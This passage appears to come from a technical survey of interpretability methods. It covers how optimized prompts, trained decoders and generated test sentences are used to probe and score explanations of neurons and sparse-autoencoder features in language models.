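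Filtering by cross-entropy can determine which method appears to activate its target best. In the story task, Graham and colleagues tried EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Its sentences were more fluent (an average cross-entropy of 5.4 instead of 8.5) but had less effect on the predicted word. GPT-4o mini still won 60% of the comparisons when sentences were limited to a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because more of its sentences fell within that range.

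### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of features in *ContextBench*, but on only 36.8% in the comparison by Cardoso and colleagues, who developed ADAPT. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| Activation measured at | Strongest token | Last token |
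| Prompts that GCG develops per run | 1 | 6 |
| Prompts that EPO develops per run | 8 | 6 |
| Iterations | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | 15 and above | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 |

The fluency filter probably explains part of EPO's lead over GCG, but not all of it. GCG does nothing to keep its text readable, and only 124 of its 306 texts in *ContextBench* fell within the fluency limits. For 22 of the 102 features, none did. Even when all texts count, EPO has the higher average score, 3.33 to GCG's 2.18.

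The number of attempts probably matters more. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as EPO with a single prompt, so GCG had three attempts per feature, while EPO developed eight prompts in each of its three runs. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts, which favoured GCG because its prompts were independent while EPO's were closely related.

Another result in *ContextBench* fits this explanation. In the experiment with average activation, GCG beat EPO on 68% of features, even with the fluency filter. The appendix lists 2,391 GCG texts for that experiment instead of 306, so GCG seems to have had far more attempts. The different measure may also have contributed. *ContextBench* also favours EPO by leaving out the early layers, where GCG did best.

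The two rankings are therefore compatible. For finding the highest activation, several independent GCG searches are better than one EPO search with the same total budget. EPO is more useful to someone who wants readable prompts, or a choice between readable and strongly activating ones. Neither benchmark compares ADAPT with EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting. Cardoso and colleagues ruled out techniques that call a large language model during the search because they would take too many resources to run for every feature, but GPT-4o adds 20 seconds to an EPO run, which suggests that the overhead can be modest.

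### Shortcuts

A search may find an easier way to raise its score than the one the researcher had in mind. The clearest example comes from the story task, in which a young politician proposes a healthcare plan and the story ends with economic experts calling the plan either "sound" or "rash". The method can rewrite only the sentence about how the politician prepared the plan, and it tries to make "rash" more likely than "sound". A person might write that the politician had ignored all advice. EPO wrote a barely grammatical sentence containing "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

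Graham and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 20 stories. EPO inserted the target word in eight of them, used a second meaning of the word in one, and reversed the meaning of a sentence with a conjunction in another. EPO-Assist inserted the word in two and used neither of the other shortcuts. Having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts seems to make shortcuts less common, though 20 stories are a small sample. GPT-4o without any search did best on this task, and changed the prediction more than EPO in 87.5% of stories. Unlike EPO-Assist, it was given the target word, which is much easier to aim for than an unexplained feature.

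When the search targets a feature, a shortcut can reveal what the feature responds to. Suppose an explanation links a feature to reckless decisions, and the search activates it with a sentence about shingles, an illness that causes a rash. That sentence would defeat the purpose of the story task, but here it suggests that the explanation is wrong and that the feature responds to the word "rash" or things associated with it, whatever the meaning. Graham and colleagues make the same point about features that respond to wording rather than to a concept. They inspected the texts by hand to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless ones.

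A researcher could exclude a feature's known trigger words from the search to find out whether anything else activates it. Thompson and colleagues did something similar when they searched for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog". They rejected every prompt that contained the word, and EPO produced prompts containing "canine" instead.

### What a high activation proves

Single-word shortcuts appear to be common even among features that seem to represent something abstract. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) studied features whose responses to reasoning text made them candidates for reasoning features. They inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning, which activated 45% to 90% of the candidates across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For these features, a high activation on a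 passage of reasoning may show only that the passage contains certain words.

Features can also activate on text that has no evident connection with their usual triggers. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that very small, deliberately chosen changes to a text could often activate features associated with unrelated content, while the language model's own representation of the text's subject stayed largely the same. Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym did not switch any of the selected features on or off.

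A strongly activating prompt found by search shows that the feature can fire on that particular text. If the text lacks the property named in the explanation, the feature responds to something other than that property. But a search that tries thousands of candidates can probably find such a text for many features, including those with a good explanation. One such text is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, especially if a small change in wording removes the activation.

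The evidence is stronger if searches from different starting texts repeatedly produce the same element, as with the number "1", and if that element also activates the feature in ordinary sentences. For the celebrity feature, a researcher could collect ordinary sentences about famous people from the past without selecting them for activation. If the feature fires on most of them, the broader explanation is probably right. If it fires only on the optimized prompts, the names may matter less than the unusual text around them.

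## Training a decoder to write inputs that share an activation

A search for strong triggers has to start again for every feature, and it returns text from only one end of the feature's range. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a language model to write inputs that give almost the same activation vector as a chosen input. The vector probably contains the information that these inputs share, and it has lost or only weakly represents whatever differs between them.

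### The set of inputs

Suppose part of a model computes almost the same vector for "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", but a different one for sentences about other people. That vector contains the information that the subject is John, but nothing about what he is doing. Huang and colleagues define the set of such inputs as

B(z) = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

Here z is the target vector, f(x) is the subject model's vector for an input x, and D is a distance. In their smaller models, D is the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1. If z has a length of 20, the set contains every input whose vector differs from z by a length of at most 2. Since the model computes a vector at every token, an input belongs to the set if the vector at any of its tokens is close enough to z.

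### Training and sampling

To find members of this set, Huang and colleagues first run many inputs through the subject model and save each one with its vector at a randomly chosen token. A second language model, the decoder, then learns to write the input when given the vector z. Training minimizes

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

which is the ordinary language-model objective with z as additional context. The decoder also receives a label for the part of the subject model that z comes from, so one decoder can serve many parts. Once trained, it writes an input directly, whereas the image generator of 2016 needed a new search for every neuron.

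Training rewards the decoder for recovering the exact input, so its samples tend to stay too close to the original. Huang and colleagues therefore add random noise to z and raise the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. They then run every sample through the subject model, measure the distance from the original z at each token, and use the smallest distance to decide whether the sample matches. They also read some samples that don't match, because these show which changes to the text alter the vector.

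At a temperature of 1, an average of 88.6% of the decoder's samples fell inside the set for a model that adds numbers, 67.7% for one that counts letters, and 58.0% for GPT-2 on sentences built from templates.

### An example from addition

The addition model has two layers, each with four attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model adds numbers between 100 and 999, one character at a time, and gets 98% of test sums right. For the input 920 + 878 = 1798, Huang and colleagues took the output of a second-layer head at the first digit of the answer, where the model has to predict the 7. The table lists six of the decoder's samples.

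| Sample | Distance | Hundreds digits | Tens digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 928 + 870 = 1798 | 0.003 | 9 and 8 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| 874 + 927 = 1801 | 0.015 | 8 and 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| 935 + 864 = 1799 | 0.051 | 9 and 8 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 844 + 958 = 1802 | 0.099 | 8 and 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 901 + 794 = 1695 | 0.211 | 9 and 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 926 + 889 = 1815 | 0.417 | 9 and 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

The first four samples, which are inside the set, all have a 9 and an 8 in the hundreds place, in either order, and tens digits that add up to 9. Their ones digits have nothing in common. So the head's output contains the hundreds digits and the sum of the tens digits, but not the order of the two numbers or their ones digits. The last two samples confirm this, since changing a hundreds digit or the sum of the tens digits moves the vector out of the set.

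The missing ones digits matter in sums like 874 + 927, where they add up to 11 and the carry passes through the tens place, making the second digit of the answer 8 instead of 7. The head's output is almost the same as for 920 + 878, where that digit is 7, so it hardly helps the model choose between the two. Huang and colleagues found that all of the model's mistakes occur on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. The model gets about 80% of these right, compared with 50% by chance, probably because other heads sometimes provide vague information about the ones digits. These make up a tenth of all sums, so a 20% error rate on them accounts for the overall error rate of 2%.

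The conclusion also depends on ε. If ε were 0.02, the printed samples would all have a 2 and a 7 in the tens place, and the head would seem to encode the two digits themselves. Both readings are correct, but at different levels of detail.

Reading only the closest samples can be seriously misleading, though. Huang and colleagues examined the vector at the plus sign in 982 + 347. No two inputs differ by more than 0.0184 at that position, so with ε at 0.1 the set contains every possible sum, and replacing the vector with its average hardly changed the model's output. The closest samples still mostly began with 98, so someone who read only those might conclude that the vector encodes the first two digits. Top-activating corpus examples can mislead in a similar way.

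### Matching compared with maximizing

Matching a vector shows which inputs produce nearly the same activation. It can therefore reveal that a change to the input, such as reversing the order of the two numbers, makes no difference. Maximizing a feature isn't aimed at finding such changes, but it shows what makes the feature fire most strongly, which matching doesn't.

An input can closely match the whole vector z and still fail to activate a feature that is active in z. Suppose z has a length of 100 and a feature with encoder weights of length 1 has an activation of 5. With ε at 0.1, the activation vector of an input in the set can be up to 10 away from z. If that whole difference points opposite to the feature's encoder direction, the feature's value before the nonlinear function falls by 10, which is enough to turn it off. The samples can therefore share the broad content of z while the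 feature fires on only some of them.

Matching can also be too strict. If a feature responds to both human faces and the windows of a house, a passage about faces will also activate many other features related to people. The decoder will then write mostly about people, so the researcher will see the windows only by starting from a passage about a house.

Matching does not show that the model uses the information found this way, so Huang and colleagues tested this separately by replacing activations with those from a slightly different input and measuring how the prediction changed.

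### Conditioning on a single feature

The method could be adapted to a single feature by replacing the vector with the feature's activation. The set would then be

{ x : |a(x) − a*| ≤ δ }

where a* is the desired activation and δ is the tolerance. This is a construction from the published method, not an experiment by Huang and colleagues, although they do suggest applying *InversionView* to parts of the activation space. They propose looking for a projection of the letter-counting model's activations that keeps only the count. For a dictionary feature, the encoder weights already define such a projection.

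The training data would be passages and their activations, collected in one pass over a corpus. The decoder would receive the feature's number and a*, and learn to write the passage. An ideal decoder would write each passage with that activation in proportion to its probability in the corpus. The three invented texts for the "for example" neuron have activations of 0, 5 and 12, so an ideal decoder asked for 5 would always write text B, the ordinary sentence that a search for the highest score never returned.

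Training on every token would probably fail, because a dictionary feature is inactive on most of them. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), because its attention heads often contribute nothing to a sentence. Training on these cases pushed the decoder toward ignoring the vector, so they used only sentences on which a head was active. They also limited this decoder to 25 heads, because each additional head makes the task harder to learn, whereas a dictionary can have more than 100,000 features.

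Rare features would probably remain difficult for the decoder because few passages in the corpus activate them. They were also difficult for the earlier generator, which was trained to write inputs for a given direction.

### Inputs the decoder never proposes

Running each sample through the subject model removes false matches, but it can't find matches that the decoder never writes. If a group of inputs is missing, the remaining samples will seem to have more in common than the full set does, and the researcher will overestimate what the vector encodes. Training partly protects against this, because a decoder that gives some training inputs a very low probability has a high loss on them.

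Huang and colleagues checked this directly for addition, which has only 900 × 900 = 810,000 possible sums. They chose eight target vectors at random and, for each one, computed every sum's distance from the target and its probability under the decoder. No sum close to a target had a disproportionately low probability. Some sums near the edge of the set were improbable at a temperature of 1, but raising the temperature to 2 or adding noise largely corrected this.

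This is strong evidence for the addition decoder, but nobody can repeat the test on ordinary text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest writing counterexamples instead. If every sample has some property, the researcher writes inputs without it and checks that they fall outside the set. All of their counterexamples fell outside it, but this check covers only the exceptions that someone thinks of.

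The two checks also don't show how the decoder behaves outside its training distribution. In one of the tasks, GPT-2 has to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When John and Mary arrived at the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An earlier study had identified 26 attention heads involved in this task, and Huang and colleagues trained a decoder on similar sentences to examine them. For one head, every sample inside the set had Justin as the recipient, so the head evidently encodes the recipient's name. Their interpretations agreed with the earlier study's for all but three heads.

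One of the three, head 5.9, seemed to contain almost no information, although earlier experiments had shown that it affects the prediction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may detect the sentence pattern, in which two names appear, one of them twice. Almost everything the decoder writes has this pattern, so its samples can't show whether the head responds to it, but samples from a decoder trained on a wider range of text might.

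The same could happen with the "for example" neuron, which also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo". A decoder trained only on English would never write that word, so its samples would make the neuron seem to respond only to English. A property that all samples share may therefore come from the vector or from the decoder's training data. Comparing these samples with samples for unrelated vectors helps to tell which. If the samples for unrelated vectors also have the property, it is not evidence about the original vector.

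### Writing text for missing SAE features

A generator can also target chosen features without additional training. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompts an ordinary chat model and measures the results with an SAE. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activations to train the model that writes the explanations.

*Less is Enough* generates text to make fine-tuning data more varied. The method first lists the task-relevant features that fire somewhere in a larger reference collection but nowhere in the fine-tuning dataset. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes a few candidate texts from a description of each missing feature, and the SAE measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature. The model then writes new texts from a second prompt that includes the strongest candidate as a good example and the weakest as a bad one. The method keeps only the new texts that activate the feature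 above a threshold.

Li and colleagues report what share of the missing features the new data activates, both when the data is generated from the description alone and when it is generated by the two-step method with examples.

| Task | Missing features | Description alone, activation above 0 | Two steps, above 0 | Description alone, above 2 | Two steps, above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 69.6% | 81.8% | 31.8% | 40.7% |
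| Reward modelling | 312 | 76.6% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | 85.2% | 91.4% | 47.4% | 52.9% |

The examples helped in every case, but at the higher threshold the two-step method still missed about half of the features or more. In a further round for toxicity detection, Li and colleagues found 113 features that the first round had not covered. The new texts activated 72 of them (63.7%).

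In these figures, a feature counts as covered if at least one text activates it, so coverage can be high even when most individual texts fail. If each text had a 20% chance of activating its feature, at least one of five texts would succeed 67% of the time. By the paper's definition, a text written for one feature can also count toward another.

Coverage seems to be weak evidence that a feature's description is correct. For toxicity detection, Li and colleagues replaced 20% of the descriptions with those of randomly selected features, and coverage fell from 81.8% to 70.6%, or from 175 features to 151. About 35 of the 175 covered features would have received a wrong description, so if every wrong description had led to failure, only about 140 would have remained. Roughly 11 of the 35 were therefore covered anyway, either by chance or by texts written for other features. A test of the descriptions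 would need a higher threshold and would have to count each text only toward the feature it was written for. It would also have to count the texts that fail to activate that feature, which this method discards.

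## Writing test sentences from an explanation

Li and colleagues wanted training data, so they discarded the passages that failed to activate a feature. A researcher who keeps these passages can use the same procedure to test an explanation, by comparing the feature's activations on texts that should activate it with its activations on texts that should not. The result also depends on how well the generator writes the texts, so a test can fail even if the explanation is correct.

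### Choosing between explanations

*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) used test sentences to choose between rival explanations. Its method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on any function that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron or a model of a brain region. SASC first runs the three-word phrases from a text collection through the function. It then draws 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest responses and prompts GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) to propose five explanations of what the 30 phrases have in common.

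For each explanation, GPT-3 writes ten sentences related to it and ten unrelated ones. The score is

score = (mean response to related sentences − mean response to unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the function's responses to the text collection. SASC returns the explanation with the highest score.

To find out how often this gives the right answer, Singh and colleagues built 54 functions with known answers. Each function responds more strongly the closer a text is in meaning to a hidden key phrase, such as "sports". The table shows how often SASC recovered the key phrase or an equivalent, and how often GPT-3's summary did so without the test sentences.

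| Setting | With test sentences | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from text on the right subject | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen collection | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the responses | 68% | 46% |

The test sentences helped in every setting. They helped most with added noise, probably in part because Singh and colleagues added it only to the responses used for the summary, not to those used for the score. Explanations with higher scores also tended to be more accurate.

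These rates are probably close to the best case, because every function has a correct explanation of one or two words, which many real features lack. The check was also lenient in places. Singh and colleagues compared the explanations with lists of keywords and corrected errors by hand. The lists for grammatical and ungrammatical text were identical, as were those for sexist and feminist text, so an explanation of one could count as correct for the other.

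They also applied SASC to directions that an earlier study had found in BERT with dictionary learning, a technique related to SAEs. SASC's explanation scored higher than the human one in 61% of cases, and the average score was 1.6 for SASC and 1.0 for humans. The comparison favours SASC because it selects explanations for a high score, whereas the people wrote theirs without any scores.

A score can also depend heavily on wording. For one direction, the human explanation, the verb "left" in the sense of leaving or exiting, scored 4.4. SASC's explanation, "leaving or being left", means nearly the same but scored only 0.9. The human version may have led GPT-3 to use the word "left" more often. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since each explanation had only ten related sentences.

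### OpenAI's revision step

SASC rejects an explanation that scores badly, whereas Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used test sentences to improve explanations. In their 2023 work on GPT-2, GPT-4 explained a neuron and proposed sentences to test the explanation. The researchers measured the neuron's activations on those sentences, and GPT-4 revised the explanation to fit the results. This single revision is now mainly of historical interest, since later systems repeat the cycle many times.

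Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation. A language model reads the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues note that researchers usually compute this score on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Few of these passages almost fit the explanation, so narrowing a broad explanation, such as the earlier one for "stop", may hardly change the score.

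### Testing explanations of brain regions

Test sentences can also show whether an explanation holds outside the model that suggested it. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, applied SASC to the human brain. They studied voxels, cubes of brain tissue 2.6 millimetres wide, instead of features. Three people had listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts its response from a language model's activations on the story. SASC, now using GPT-4, then explained which phrases raised the predicted response, giving explanations such as "food preparation" and "measurements".

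An explanation that fits the formula may still be wrong about the brain, so Antonello and colleagues scanned the same people again. They chose 17 voxels per person with reliable predictions and diverse explanations. GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph centred on one voxel's explanation, and the participants read them in the scanner. The researchers compared each voxel's response to the paragraph written for it with its average response to the other paragraphs. All the paragraphs compared came from the same generator and the same story, which rules out many differences in style.

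Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph, where chance would give about half. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations and was statistically significant in each of the three people. Antonello and colleagues estimate that the largest increase they could have achieved was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. These results are good evidence that many of the explanations name something that raises the response. Success was less common in a later test on small regions of the prefrontal cortex, where 47 of 73 regions in one person and 21 of 128 in another showed a significant increase. That test was stricter because each region had to reach significance on its own.

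An explanation can pass a test without being specific to one region. Three regions of the brain respond to places, and the paragraphs written for each also activated the other two. Antonello and colleagues therefore looked for explanations that would activate one region but not the others. "Location names" worked for one region and, more surprisingly, "unappetizing foods" for another. The explanation for the third, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three. A single explanation may also be incomplete. When the researchers tested two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one raised the response.

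Antonello and colleagues checked why some voxels failed the test. A language model rated how well the phrases in each paragraph matched its explanation. The match was strong throughout and barely correlated with success (−0.05), so poor writing was an unlikely cause. The formulas also predicted stronger responses to the paragraphs. For a voxel with the explanation "surprise", the formula predicted an increase of 1.38 standard deviations, but the real response fell by 0.14. The researchers concluded that most failures came from inaccurate formulas. A test on a language model avoids this problem because the researcher can read the feature's activation directly.

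Antonello and colleagues also compared prompting with a form of guided decoding, in which they steered a language model's hidden states in the direction that predicted a stronger response. They measured the results with the formulas instead of new scans. Steering produced single paragraphs that raised the predicted response in one person but failed in another. Even for the person in whom steering worked, full stories written by prompting raised the predicted response more. However, the formulas that scored the text were based on a different model from the one being steered, so the steering had to carry over between models. Steering a subject model toward its own feature does not have this handicap.

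### Generation scoring and the contexts it misses

The simplest way to score test sentences is to count how many activate the feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in July 2024 and called it generation scoring. A language model reads the explanation and writes the ten texts to be scored.

EleutherAI also objected that the generated sentences may not be varied enough to test an explanation. Its example was a version of the earlier "stop" feature that fires on the word after "don't" or "won't". An explanation covering every "stop" would be too broad, and a varied set of test sentences would show this, because the feature would stay at zero on "The bus stop was empty". But if the generator happened to write only sentences with "don't stop", all ten would activate the feature and the explanation would pass. The researcher would also never learn that the feature fires after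 "won't".

More sentences help only if the generator sometimes writes the missing phrase. If it used "won't stop" in 5% of its sentences, a set of ten would miss the phrase 60% of the time, and a set of 50 would miss it 8% of the time.

An explanation that is too narrow is even harder to catch. If the explanation is that the feature fires on "stop" after "don't", the generator will write sentences that fit it, and the explanation will get a perfect score. As with the buffer feature and "Buffy", corpus examples would probably be needed to find what the explanation leaves out.

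EleutherAI scored 300 explanations of GPT-2 SAE features, and for a significant share of them, the sentences written from the explanation did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the generator may have written poorly or that the explanations may have left out context the feature needs, but the experiment did not separate these causes. A later paper from the same group, by Paulo and colleagues, introduces five scoring methods, none of which is generation scoring.

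### A pass-or-fail test

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) scores the comparison as a pass or a fail. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The explanation passes if the first five have a higher average activation than the neutral five. The Input Score is the share of explanations that pass.

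The researchers compared explanations of 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some were based on top-activating corpus examples. Others were based only on the neuron's effect on the output, using either the tokens its output direction favours or the tokens whose scores change most when they amplify the neuron.

| Source of the explanation | Input Score |
|---|---|
| Top corpus examples | 85.6% |
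| Several candidates from corpus examples, with the best chosen by simulation | 89.8% |
| Tokens that the neuron's direction favours | 71.2% |
| Tokens that change most under amplification | 74.0% |
| Corpus examples and tokens that change under amplification | 87.2% |

Explanations based on corpus examples thus predicted what activates a neuron better than explanations based on the neuron's effects. But the test is easy for neurons. One of the two averages has to be higher, so an unrelated explanation would still pass about half the time by chance. A score of 71.2% is therefore only about 21 points above chance.

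Dictionary features are different because they are usually inactive. If all ten sentences leave the feature at zero, the averages are equal and the explanation fails, so a random explanation will rarely pass. But a single weak activation among the first five sentences is enough to pass if the neutral ones have none. This may reward long explanations, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect give the generator more chances to include an activating token. They acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how a feature behaves.

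The same paper shows how much the outcome can depend on the form of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead because no passage in its text collection had activated them. For each feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences from explanations based on the feature's outputs, and assembled 1,450 sequences from the tokens behind those explanations. In the model's main stream of hidden states, 491 of the features (62%) activated on at least one of their texts, as did 85 of those in its feed-forward layers (9.1%).

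Gemini's sentences activated only 70 of these 576 features, while a prompt with a single token after the usual start-of-text marker activated 423. Someone who had tested only Gemini's sentences would have concluded that most of the features were dead. The single-token result shows that these 423 features can fire, but one token is hardly normal text, so it doesn't show that they fire in ordinary writing.

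### Clarity and the other scores in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined generated sentences with corpus passages. Their score for generated text, Clarity, compares the sentences that a generator writes from an explanation with random passages from the Pile. Take every possible pair of one generated and one random text, and let P be the share of pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation. Then

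Clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is 0.8 if the generated text produces the higher activation in 90% of the pairs, and 0 if it does so in half of them. Because Clarity is an absolute value, a neuron can also score well if its activation is consistently lower on the generated text, since some neurons may represent a concept through negative values.

The way ties are counted matters when the target is a dictionary feature. If the feature is at zero on every text, the generated text never activates it more than a random passage does, so P is 0 and the printed formula gives a perfect Clarity of 1. Counting each tie as half a win, the usual convention for this kind of measure, makes P equal to 0.5 and Clarity equal to 0. Under that convention, if a feature never fires on the random passages and fires on a share s of the generated texts, then P = s + (1 − s)/2 and Clarity equals s, the feature's sensitivity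 on those texts.

Using random passages also avoids asking a generator for text that lacks a concept. Such a request may make the writing unnatural, and Puri and colleagues compare it to asking someone not to think about pink elephants. However, random passages usually differ from the test sentences in subject and style as well, so they make an easy comparison. Sentences that differ only in the claimed property would be a harder test.

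Responsiveness, Purity and Faithfulness measure what Clarity leaves out. For Responsiveness and Purity, a language model rates whether corpus passages contain the concept, and the researchers discard partial matches. Responsiveness applies Clarity's formula to the rated passages instead of the generated and random texts. Purity measures whether only passages containing the concept produce the strongest activations. Faithfulness measures how much the model writes about the concept when the researchers change the feature's activation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which explains features with structured patterns instead of free text, adopts all four scores.

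*FADE* describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having some experience behind you. Its explanation was just "belt". Responsiveness and Purity were high because the corpus passages that activated the feature did contain the word. Clarity was low because the generator wrote about belts in general, so the mistake showed up only in the generated sentences. Another feature had several unrelated meanings. Its explanation described the main one correctly, and only the low Purity showed that there were others.

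Puri and colleagues also found that explanations with high simulation scores can still have such problems. Among existing explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better Clarity and Responsiveness than a random sample, and their Purity was worse.

The corpus ratings also contain errors. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93.4% of the passages without the concept and 79.3% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 44.8% of the partial matches. Discarding partial matches removes many doubtful ratings, but it may also remove the passages that would show where a concept ends.

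### Four scores for one feature

These methods can give very different impressions of the same feature. Take the earlier example of a feature that fires on 200 of 1,000,000 corpus passages and on 19% of the passages that contain its concept. Suppose it always fires with the same strength and never fires on the comparison texts, and the generated sentences resemble the concept passages in the corpus.

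| Score | Result for this feature |
|---|---|
| Generation scoring | 1.9 of 10 sentences on average |
| Input Score | The explanation passes 65% of the time |
| Clarity, with ties as half | 0.19 on average |
| SASC | 13.4 standard deviations on average |

Generation scoring and Clarity both show that the feature misses most of its concept. It usually still passes the pass-or-fail test, because one activating sentence in five is enough. Its SASC score is high only because the feature is rare. If the feature fires with strength a on a share r of the corpus, its activation has a standard deviation of a · √(r(1 − r)), which is about 0.014 · a here. The two sets of sentences differ by 0.19 · a on average, and dividing this by the standard deviation gives 13.4.

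A feature that fired on 1% of the corpus and on every sentence with its concept would score only 10.1. SASC's score therefore suits comparisons between explanations of the same feature, which is how Singh and colleagues mainly use it, but not comparisons between different dictionary features. The share of test sentences that activate each feature is easier to interpret when comparing different features.

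### Four readings of a failed test

If a generator writes ten sentences from the explanation "belt" and only one activates the feature, the explanation may be wrong or too vague. The generator may also have written poor sentences, or the feature may fire on only part of a concept that the explanation describes well. The activations alone can't distinguish these cases, but three checks can narrow them down.

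| Cause | Do the test sentences fit the explanation? | Do corpus passages that activate the feature fit it? | Does a narrower explanation pass on new sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor writing | Often not | Yes | Not needed |
| Wrong explanation | Yes | No | No |
| Vague explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature misses part of its concept | Yes | Yes | No |

The first check is to read the sentences, or to have another model rate them, as Antonello and colleagues did with their paragraphs. This catches sentences that don't fit the explanation, but not those that fit it and are still unlike normal text. A generator may write short, simple sentences when the feature needs several lines of context, or use the same phrasing every time. A second generator or a different prompt can help reveal these problems. Antonello and colleagues tried two prompts for their stories, and one produced noticeably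 stronger responses.

If the sentences are sound, the next step is to check the explanation against the corpus. A wrong explanation will usually fail there too, because the passages that activate the feature won't contain the concept. The passages that activate the belt feature do contain it, so that explanation is at least partly right. The check needs passages from the whole range of activations, not just the top examples.

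Whether the explanation is too vague or the feature has gaps, the passages that activate the feature contain the concept, but many other texts with the concept don't activate it. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can compare the sentences that worked with those that didn't and look for a narrower explanation. If the one success was "She already had ten marathons under her belt", the expression "under her belt" is an obvious candidate. The researcher should then test it on new sentences, because almost any detail of a single success, including the marathons, would separate it from the other nine sentences.

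If the new sentences activate the feature, the first explanation was too vague. If no narrower explanation works, the feature probably has gaps, though people may not have thought of the right explanation. It also helps to look for other features that fire on the failed sentences, like the algebra feature in the earlier example of feature absorption.

The distinction between these two cases depends partly on what a short explanation can express. "Mathematics other than algebra" describes the gap exactly, so the feature would pass with that explanation. In the example by Kim and colleagues, two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics without any discernible rule, so no short phrase describes what each one misses. In practice, a feature misses part of its concept when its exceptions are too irregular to describe briefly.

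When test sentences don't activate the feature, the remedy depends on the cause. A better explanation helps if the original was wrong or vague, and a better generator or prompt helps if the generator was at fault. But if the feature itself has gaps, rewriting the explanation won't make the feature a reliable detector of the concept. To measure such gaps, a researcher can leave out the explanation and have the generator imitate passages that activate the feature. If the imitations don't activate it, the explanation can't be the reason.

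## Writing test sentences from a feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues built their 2025 sensitivity study on such imitations. They give a generator passages that activate a feature, without an explanation, and have it write similar ones. They argue that explanations work well for testing neurons, which are a fixed part of the model, so a failed test counts against the explanation. A dictionary feature comes from imperfect training, so if a sentence written from an explanation doesn't activate it, either the feature or the explanation may be at fault. Without an explanation, a failure suggests the feature is at fault, provided the new text resembles the originals.

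### Fifteen excerpts and ten new texts

For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text. They took the ten strongest and sampled five more, favoring higher activations. They then cut each example down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the 15 excerpts with the activating tokens in curly braces. They prompted it to keep whatever all the excerpts had in common and to vary only what varied among them. They had it write ten new texts in a single query because separate queries had produced less varied ones. They ran these texts through the subject model and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of texts that activated it, counting any activation above zero.

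In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues suspect that some descriptions were too general. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for explaining features from their decoder directions, gives an example. Neuronpedia describes one feature as responding to lasting, enduring or eternal states, but its most active token is always "forever". A generator given the description might well write "eternal", while one shown "forever" in braces 15 times would probably repeat it.

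### What the filters exclude

The study covers only features that passed two filters. A feature needed at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, which excludes features that fire less than about once in 133,000 tokens. It also had to activate on at least 90% of its shortened excerpts, or 14 of 15. Without this second filter, a feature that needs a long context would fail on the new texts simply because they are short.

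The second filter removed most features from the larger dictionaries. The table gives averages for the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Features in the SAE | Features checked | Features remaining | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

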